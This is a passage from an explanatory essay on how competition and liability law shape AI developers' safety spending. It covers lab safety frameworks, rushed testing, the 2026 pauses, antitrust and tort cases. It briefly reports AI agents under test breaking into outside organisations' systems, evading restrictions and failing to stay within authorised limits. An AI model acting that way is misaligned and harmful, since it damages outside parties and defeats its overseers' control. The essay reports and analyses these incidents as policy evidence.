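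In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most of the credit goes to whoever publishes a structure first. The biologists deposit their results in a public database that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so quality is unusually easy to measure. The most promising projects attracted the most competitors, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists in publicly funded consortia, who had less to gain from publishing first. This suggests that the race, rather than the difficulty of the projects, lowered the quality. Hill and Stein estimated that improving the poor structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971.

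English public hospitals, by contrast, improved when they faced more competition. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015) estimates this effect using differences in the number of nearby hospitals that arose from politics rather than hospital quality. Governments avoid closing hospitals where they expect a close election, so those areas have more hospitals. One additional rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations, and more patients survived heart attacks.

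An earlier study of the same health service, *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008), found that competition had made care worse in the 1990s. Hospitals with more competition had shorter waits but more deaths after heart attacks. During that decade, the organisations that bought hospital care could negotiate prices and see waiting times, but death rates were not public. By the time of the later study, the government had fixed most prices, so hospitals had to attract patients in other ways.

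| Setting | How competitors win | Who suffers from poor quality | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Passing the customer's car | Mostly other people | Worse |
| Protein structures | Publishing first | Later researchers | Worse |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Low prices and short waits | Patients, who could not see death rates | Worse survival, shorter waits |
| English hospitals, 2000s | Quality, at mostly fixed prices | Patients | Better |

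Whether competition raises or lowers quality seems to depend mainly on whether the people who choose a product can see its quality and would suffer if it were poor. A firm that can win customers by charging less also has less reason to compete on quality.

### What customers of AI firms can see

Business customers soon notice a model's mistakes, so competition should make models more reliable, just as it improved English hospitals in the 2000s. But customers cannot tell how thoroughly a developer tested whether its model would help someone make a virus, and they would probably not be the victims if it did.

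Safety filters may resemble emissions tests, because customers who find them too strict can switch to a developer with looser ones. Nobody has measured how often customers do this.

If developers choose and pay their own outside auditors, an auditor that fails many models may lose business to a more lenient one, as a strict inspection station does.

Job candidates may notice precautions that customers overlook. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asked them to say so to the companies they had turned down. He claims that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it a strong force, although he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. His account is plausible because skilled researchers are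 scarce, but he gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

### Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competitors' actions in their safety frameworks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI could lower its requirements for a particular kind of danger if another developer built or released a model that posed that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly. It promised to "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information supporting this claim.

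In the accompanying post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says the exception applies when a rival "releases" a high-risk system. The full policy also covers a rival that only develops one, so OpenAI could invoke the exception earlier than a reader of the post would expect.

OpenAI reasons that safeguards prevent less harm when criminals can use another model instead. Suppose its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests. If no other model could help, weakening the filters to stop only 80% would let through four times as many. But if a rival's equally capable model answers every request, the people OpenAI turns away can use that one, so weakening the filters adds little to the total harm. The rival's behaviour has therefore reduced Δp in OpenAI's calculation.

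If two companies both adopted OpenAI's clause, they could not keep undercutting each other. Once one had lowered its safeguards to just above the other's, the clause would not permit the company with the weaker safeguards to go lower. But a single reckless company without such a policy could still give all the others a reason to weaken their safeguards.

How far the conditions restrain OpenAI depends on who decides whether they are met. Under the framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. The people who decide whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards are thus also responsible for keeping up with that rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, describes the 2025 version as better organised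 than its predecessor. It also says the policy is "not much of a commitment" in practice, because OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI has been slow to replace the framework, which it had expected to update before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest level of danger. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. The safety posts that OpenAI published between 7 October and 9 November do not include a new version.

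Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. From October 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to create a serious danger without equivalent protection. Semafor reported that under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

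Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed point for stopping development, danger could grow gradually without ever triggering an alarm.

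OpenAI's exception depends on a rival behaving badly, whereas Anthropic's can apply when a rival is merely close behind, however careful that rival is. Anthropic's policy thus resembles the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can take more precautions when it is further ahead. Both policies show that the companies take competition into account, but not how much safety work they have cut because of it. Bengio and colleagues note that most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

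### Reports of shorter testing

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to examine its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers did not find some of its dangerous abilities until two months into the work. People familiar with the process blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

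OpenAI's framework, published the same month, gives a partly technical explanation for shorter testing. New training methods let the company improve its models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check those tests. A shorter testing period can therefore result from better tools. But automation would have saved little time in the laboratory trial in Massachusetts.

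The press reports are based largely on accounts from anonymous staff and testers, and readers cannot tell from them how much of the haste was due to rivals rather than other causes, such as investors or a launch date that managers had already announced. The timing of GPT-4o's launch suggests that competition mattered, but a company without close rivals might also have rushed to meet its own deadline.

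### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. More incidents followed at OpenAI. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Both companies responded with steps that the race models would not predict for firms that cared only about speed.

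| When | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic suspended some risky training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work | Its models had entered outside systems |
| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | Its agents had evaded restrictions |
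| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests found that this model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had "a real competitive cost". Its new monitoring of its models also adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, according to Constantin. OpenAI made both sacrifices despite fierce competition.

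But the pauses in August and September came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had intruded on outsiders. By then the companies knew the danger was real and were facing angry victims and government investigations. The incidents raised both Δp and s in the firm's calculation. The pauses are therefore good evidence that AI firms will pay to stop a danger that has appeared, but much weaker evidence that they will pay to look for one that hasn't.

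Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of foresight, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model reached customers. But it might have judged the same result differently before the summer's incidents. OpenAI also continued work on other products. It published safety documentation for a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in late October. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers.

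Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of restraint without a new incident. The company moved the start of training from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety or security was unsatisfactory by January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others would follow.

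In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days, and a rival that kept up that pace for six weeks would lengthen its models' time horizon by about 25%. If the delay also postpones the model's release by six weeks, and Anthropic loses 5% of its revenue during that time, the delay would cost the company about $390 million.

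Anthropic's shares rose by about 9% on the day it announced a delay to its next frontier model, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Share prices in the industry had been volatile, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. Still, the rise is some evidence against the fear that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

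The delay's timing also made it less risky for Anthropic. Its closest rival had recently paused its own most advanced work, and Anthropic had plenty of cash because it had gone public eleven days earlier. Anthropic therefore showed less independence than if it had waited while its rival raced ahead. Fudenberg and Koh would also expect this behaviour if firms can restrain each other. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause regardless of its rivals, so its written policy was a poor guide to its decision to delay nine months later.

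### Attempts to slow down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support for pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

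Signing a letter or praising an essay requires little of a company. On 29 September, six companies went further and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed such initiatives but argued that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its commitments.

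Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Amodei then proposed a law that would require developers to assess risks before training or using powerful models internally, and would let the government block unsafe ones. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

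Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of its own, but for only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to impose. The gap roughly indicates how cautious a company thinks it can be on its own, though Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's. OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient each time a model passes an agreed level of ability, so that careful companies do not fall behind. The company complained that it had been making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Hidden capabilities cause the same problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company cannot tell whether its competitors are also showing restraint.

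To help solve this problem, OpenAI released figures for its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

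Neither plan has become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic, and President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. Others want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from new competitors.

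### What competition law allows

That suspicion is one reason rivals cannot simply agree to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts normally treat an agreement that does nothing but limit output as illegal, without considering whether it had any benefits. Companies and executives can face criminal charges, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

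A promise by several developers to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict competition, and safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its members should not bid against each other because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

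Cooperation on a technical standard can hold back improvements. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers that agreed on a common level of testing might likewise treat it as a maximum.

Companies can still cooperate in many ways. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of joint research, so companies can probably develop shared tests as long as each remains free to decide when to release its models. The Accord's audits and internal controls look fairly safe legally for the same reason, though government encouragement would not by itself make an illegal agreement lawful. Companies can also lobby jointly for regulation.

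Antitrust law allows each company to watch its rivals and slow down on its own, the kind of restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe. Publicly offering to slow down if others do the same is riskier, because American regulators have treated similar offers about prices as invitations to collude. Antitrust law therefore makes it hardest for companies to give each other the assurance they need most, that a rival will wait too. A waiting period required by Congress would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement.

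## How liability should work and what other industries show

Liability raises s, the share of the harm that a firm bears. Tort law lets injured people sue a company even if they never bought anything from it. If every victim sued, won and promptly collected the full amount, s would be 1, and the developer in the invented case would spend $10 million on testing to save itself $50 million. In practice, many victims never sue, cannot prove their case, wait decades to be paid or find that the company cannot pay. Older industries show how much these failures matter and which ones legislators have fixed.

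### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In the invented case, a court that knew the figures would find a developer negligent for skipping the tests, but a developer that ran them would owe nothing even if the model still caused the harm.

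Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

A court applying the negligence rule has to decide what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult while developers disagree about how much testing is enough. Under strict liability, the court only has to decide who caused the harm. The company then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, including those no judge would have thought of.

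Strict liability also makes a company account for the risk that remains after it has taken reasonable care. In the hypothetical case, the tested model still has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, an expected loss of $50 million. A developer that expected to earn $30 million from the model would release it under a negligence rule but hold it back under strict liability.

The negligence rule has an advantage when a company can't pay damages in full. MacMinn (2002) points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the two rules then give different incentives. The table shows this for the invented case, where the tests cost $10 million, assuming that a court would certainly hold the company liable.

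| Company's assets | Saving from the tests under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $700 million | $7 million | $14 million |
| $400 million | $4 million | $8 million |

Under strict liability, the tests halve the chance of having to pay. Under negligence, they remove it, so the saving is twice as large. The company with $700 million would therefore run the tests only under negligence, and the company with $400 million would skip them under either rule.

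### How much of the harm reaches the firm

Once a disaster has happened, the amount a firm can expect to pay is

(chance that a court holds it liable) × (the smaller of damages and assets)

Suppose an AI system causes $100 billion of harm, the developer has assets of $20 billion, and victims have a 50% chance of winning. The developer expects to pay 50% of $20 billion, or $10 billion. Its share of the harm, s, is one tenth, the same as in the invented case. The share would be smaller in a larger disaster, because the developer still couldn't pay more than $20 billion.

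| Harm | What the firm expects to pay | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $2.5 billion | 50% |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

A defendant whom victims cannot catch and one who cannot pay need different remedies. Legal scholars long used the same terms for both, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If a firm with ample assets escapes liability half the time, a court can restore the full deterrent by doubling the damages when it catches the firm. Doubling the damages would not further deter the firm in the $100 billion example, because it would still lose only its $20 billion.

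### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects a firm's behaviour. A firm that could lose only $20 billion has too little reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster. An emergency plan that would reduce the damage to $30 billion would also look like a waste of money to the firm, because it would lose its $20 billion either way.

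The assets that count are those victims could collect from after the disaster, which may be worth far less than the company was the day before. Much of an AI developer's market value rests on future sales, which a disaster could end. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as buildings or computers, generally collect before accident victims do, so heavy borrowing against those assets leaves less for victims.

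A large company can also put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent normally loses only what it had invested in it. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured how this protection affects pollution. Under American law, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million a site. Until 1998, courts in some parts of the country made parent companies pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's clean-up if they had controlled the subsidiary or could have. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself.

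The ruling changed little where courts had already followed a narrow rule, so Akey and Appel used plants in those areas for comparison. They compared plants that belonged to the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution.

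Neither output nor employment changed detectably, which suggests that the plants polluted more because they took less care. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, where the parent was most likely to need the protection from liability. Investors seem to have valued this protection, because shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% around the court hearing.

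This is strong evidence that liability influences safety spending, since the ruling came from outside the companies and changed little else. The effect was modest, but the change in the law was also modest, because the subsidiaries remained liable and most could pay for at least part of a clean-up.

### Making firms carry cover

Legislators can deal with judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the harm they cause, by requiring them to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, but can make them less careful otherwise.

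In the invented case, the model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, so full insurance would cost at least $100 million without the tests. With them, it would cost $50 million. An insurer that could check whether the developer had run the tests would offer the lower premium, and the developer would spend $10 million on testing to save $50 million. If the insurer could not check, it would charge every developer the same, and no developer would save anything by testing. An insured developer would then have even less reason to test than an uninsured company with $400 million in assets, which would save $4 million.

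Economists were able to test this in Texas, where oil drillers could pollute groundwater, declare bankruptcy and leave the state to deal with the damage. From 2001, a new law required drillers to buy private insurance or a bond (another company's guarantee to pay if the driller cannot) to cover damage beyond their own assets. Insurers and bond providers based their prices on each driller's finances and safety record.

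Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare small drillers, many of which could have escaped their debts through bankruptcy, with large ones that would have had to pay anyway. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the law took effect, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully. If an industry-wide change such as better equipment or stricter inspectors had caused the drop, the large drillers should have improved too.

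Part of the improvement came from the firms with the worst records giving up drilling. Others produced less. Boomhower found that most of this production moved to larger firms with better records. Some expensive production stopped, but it may have been doing more harm than good. Shavell warned that such requirements can also drive out small firms whose work benefits society, and a similar rule for AI could drive out small developers.

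Compulsory cover works only up to the amount the law requires. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports on an analysis of 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas. In those states, the money set aside to clean up old wells covers less than 2% of the projected $151.3 billion cost. For the rest, the states depend on each driller having money left when its wells run dry.

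### Proving who caused the harm

In most civil cases, victims have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury. Suppose a town normally has 100 cases of a disease each year, and pollution from a factory raises the number to 150. Each patient has a one in three chance of being ill because of the factory, so none can meet the standard. The factory pays nothing for the 50 extra cases. If the pollution raised the number to 250, each patient would have a 60% chance, and the factory might have to pay for all 250, including the 100 it did not cause.

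A developer whose model increased cyberattacks by 50% would benefit in the same way as the first factory. Victims would usually struggle to find out even whether their attackers had used AI, let alone which company's AI.

It can be hard to prove causation even against a company with plenty of money, as *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) describes. DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in people's blood. The plant released more than 1.7 million pounds of it between 1951 and 2003. The neighbours did not know the chemical existed until a family of farmers sued over their dead cattle.

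Several lucky events then helped the victims. West Virginia's highest court had just begun allowing people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical check-ups before they fell ill. In Minnesota, which had no such rule, a similar case against 3M, the chemical's supplier, stalled. The victims' lawyers in West Virginia used $70 million from a settlement to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, and about 65,000 took part. In 2012, an independent panel that analysed the results linked PFOA to six diseases, including two cancers. In 2017, DuPont settled about 3,500 individual claims for $670 million.

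### How delay made pollution pay

By 1984, DuPont's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic to animals. The company had monitored seven babies whose mothers had worked with the chemical, and two had birth defects. That year, employees found PFOA in local tap water. Senior managers met in May to choose between giving up PFOA, building an incinerator to destroy the waste, and carrying on. They carried on and more than doubled production.

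Shapira and Zingales worked out what these choices were worth at the time, using internal documents that emerged in the lawsuits. The amounts in the table are discounted to 1984 values.

| | 1984 value |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from making Teflon with PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the neighbours' health | $369 million |
| Everything DuPont paid in fines and settlements from 1997 to 2017 | About $100 million |

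The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases among 70,000 people and leaves out environmental damage. Even so, the incinerator would have prevented almost $20 of harm for each dollar it cost. But DuPont's managers would have expected to save money by building it only if they saw more than a 19% chance of the company ever having to pay (18.8 ÷ 100).

DuPont eventually paid over $1.1 billion, but the delay removed most of that sum's value. At the 9.8% annual interest rate Shapira and Zingales used, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984. Payments of about $474 million in 2005 were worth more than twice as much, because they came 12 years earlier. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had paid everything ten years sooner, the total would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself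 at a 7.4% chance of getting caught.

The delay also protected individuals. By the time the press took a serious interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 people who had sat on the board in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no sign that the reputations of the business executives responsible had been damaged.

It is less certain that managers in 1984 thought the chance of having to pay was below 19%. The documents don't include their own estimate. Shapira and Zingales argue that it took four unlikely events to catch DuPont, and that four independent events with a 50% chance each would all happen only about 6% of the time. This probably understates the danger as it looked at the time, because it counts only the way victims did succeed, and they might have succeeded in other ways, such as through a whistleblower or a different lawyer.

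The case also covers only one company, which Shapira and Zingales chose because its reputation made such conduct seem unlikely. It shows that a solvent, respected firm can profit from serious harm, but not how often this happens.

Courts can reduce the effect of delay by adding interest to damages from the date of the harm. If the interest rate matched the firm's discount rate, the firm would gain nothing by waiting. According to Shapira and Zingales, most American states cap this interest, and victims' lawyers rarely fight for it.

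### Punitive damages for near-disasters

No court can make a company pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves nobody to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. He proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the danger of a catastrophe, courts should make the company compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages (an amount beyond compensation) that reflect the larger disaster the same conduct might have caused.

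Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident at a hospital, and a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $500,000 from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. Under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay at most $500,000, plus whatever assets it might lose in the catastrophe. To make the developer expect to pay the full $100 million as well, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages after the hospital accident, because that accident has only a 1% chance of happening.

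This would give the developer a reason to look for the flaw before it caused any harm. It would also make the developer pay while the company still existed and victims could still sue. But a developer with less than about $10 billion could not pay the award, so the proposal depends on compulsory insurance. The version Weil was due to present at Harvard in February 2026 combined punitive damages with strict liability and an insurance requirement that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

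In a comment on his own work, Weil concedes that liability will not sufficiently deter firms from risking a catastrophe if smaller incidents of the same kind are unlikely to happen first. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier case in which to award punitive damages. Weil doubts that any politically realistic policy would do much about such risks.

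A developer could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the example, it might spend $60 million to repair the flaw or $5 million on a filter that protects only hospitals. Either would spare it the $10 billion award, so it would choose the filter, and the risk of a catastrophe would not change. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could be a problem. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on how much a precaution against the small harm also reduces the risk of the large one. Courts would then award little for an accident that a simple filter could have prevented, so the developer would have less reason to buy the filter but still no reason to repair the flaw.

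The size of the award depends on a probability that nobody knows. If one expert witness put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 and another at one in a million, the right award would be $100 billion by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second. Bengio and colleagues warn that scientists cannot yet give reliable numbers for such risks, and courts would face the same problem.

American law would also have to change to allow the award in the example, which is 200 times the compensation. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

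Weil also recognises that liability cannot stop a race between labs. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that one lab's actions may push others to hurry, but thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first lab pay for harm the others then cause. For these and other reasons, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators set proper rules. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem, the harm that developers leave others to bear.

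Supporters of liability and supporters of regulation disagree partly about who knows more. A regulator has to work out which precautions are worth taking, whereas liability leaves that to the developer, which has the models and the staff. But liability gives the developer the right incentive only if victims can trace the harm to that developer and collect damages, and for the largest disasters they cannot. A regulator can act before any harm occurs.

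### How liability can discourage foresight

In the calculations so far, more liability always makes a firm more careful. But liability can also discourage a firm from looking for risks, because its written risk analysis may later be used as evidence against it.

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to passengers severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi explains that the jury set such a high figure partly because the company had analysed the risk of burns and the cost of changing the design. The judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

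*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested whether jurors punish companies for analyzing risks. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service were asked to judge a car accident. In some versions, the carmaker had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the harm it would prevent and decided not to make it. Participants awarded punitive damages more often in those versions, and the awards were larger when the company's analysis had placed a higher value on safety.

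Viscusi attributes the second result to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Suppose a design change would cost $40 million and save ten lives. A company that values a life at $3 million writes in its report that the change would bring $30 million in benefits, and decides against it. A company that values a life at $1 million writes $10 million. Jurors who want to keep the company from profiting from its decision have to award more than the number in its report, so the company that cared more about safety pays more.

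The experiment concerned companies that had studied a risk and then done nothing about it. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun considered people's reaction unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. Ford had used a similar analysis to reject an $11 change that would have made the car safer. Some jurors may object to a company trading other people's lives for its own savings, rather than to the analysis itself. A company that acts on its findings probably has much less to fear from jurors, although the experiment did not establish this.

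Researchers also disagree about how much such experiments reveal about real trials. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticises related work by Viscusi and a colleague as too weak a basis for changing the law. Real jurors hear both sides for weeks and discuss the case with each other. But discussion may not help. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book covering about twenty mock jury experiments, including some of Viscusi's, reports that deliberation made awards larger and more erratic.

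Even a moderate fear of this kind can cancel the incentive to run tests. In the invented case, the developer bears a tenth of the harm, so testing reduces its expected liability from $10 million to $5 million. But if the written results helped victims prove their case and doubled the developer's share to a fifth, its expected liability after testing would be 1% × 20% × $5 billion, or $10 million, the same as without testing. If its share rose to three tenths, testing would leave it worse off even before counting the cost of the tests.

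DuPont behaved as if it had made this calculation. When scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An in-house lawyer ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down about the chemical, and recipients of a 1994 memo on its effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

### Protecting the analysis or punishing its absence

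Legislators could bar victims from using a company's internal risk analysis in court. American law already gives hospitals' patient safety reports some protection like this, so that staff will discuss mistakes openly. But a general rule would also help companies that find a danger and hide it. The lawsuits against DuPont succeeded largely because of internal emails, which the victims might never have seen under such a rule. A narrower rule could protect an analysis only if the company promptly gave it to a regulator and acted on it.

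Judges rather than juries could set punitive damages. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi, 2000), a sample of state judges made fewer errors than jurors about the risks and were less inclined to think that any risk at all was unacceptable. Having judges set damages would reduce the penalty for careful analysis without hiding any evidence, though it would not help a company whose analysis showed that it had been careless.

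Shapira and Zingales want the law to discourage companies from staying ignorant of the risks they create. When a company has destroyed documents, they want courts to presume that the contents would have counted against it, as the judge did after one of DuPont's toxicologists destroyed his notes. They also support orders that make companies pay for independent research into the risks they create, and lawsuits against directors who keep no record of discussing a danger central to their business. They propose giving employees who report pollution a share of the penalty. People who report fraud against the American government can receive 15% of it, and Shapira and Zingales think that someone at DuPont would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars.

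Under these proposals, a developer without test results would no longer be safer in court than one with bad results, so it would have less reason to avoid testing. Higher penalties alone would not achieve this and might make matters worse, because they would give firms more reason to avoid producing evidence that could be used against them.

### Evidence from medicine

Doctors and hospitals face more lawsuits than almost any other profession, so economists have often studied whether liability makes them more careful. Many American states limit the damages patients can receive for pain and suffering, so researchers can compare patient safety before and after a limit takes effect.

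Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that adopted such limits between 2003 and 2005. Avoidable events in hospitals, such as surgeons leaving an object inside a patient or staff causing an infection, gradually became more common in these states than in states that did not change their law. This is what one would expect if the threat of lawsuits had been making hospitals more careful.

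Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no sign that limits on damages made care worse, but they found that care may improve when a state redefines negligence to hold its doctors to a higher standard. Their evidence suggests that what the law expects doctors to do matters more than how much they must pay for failing to do it.

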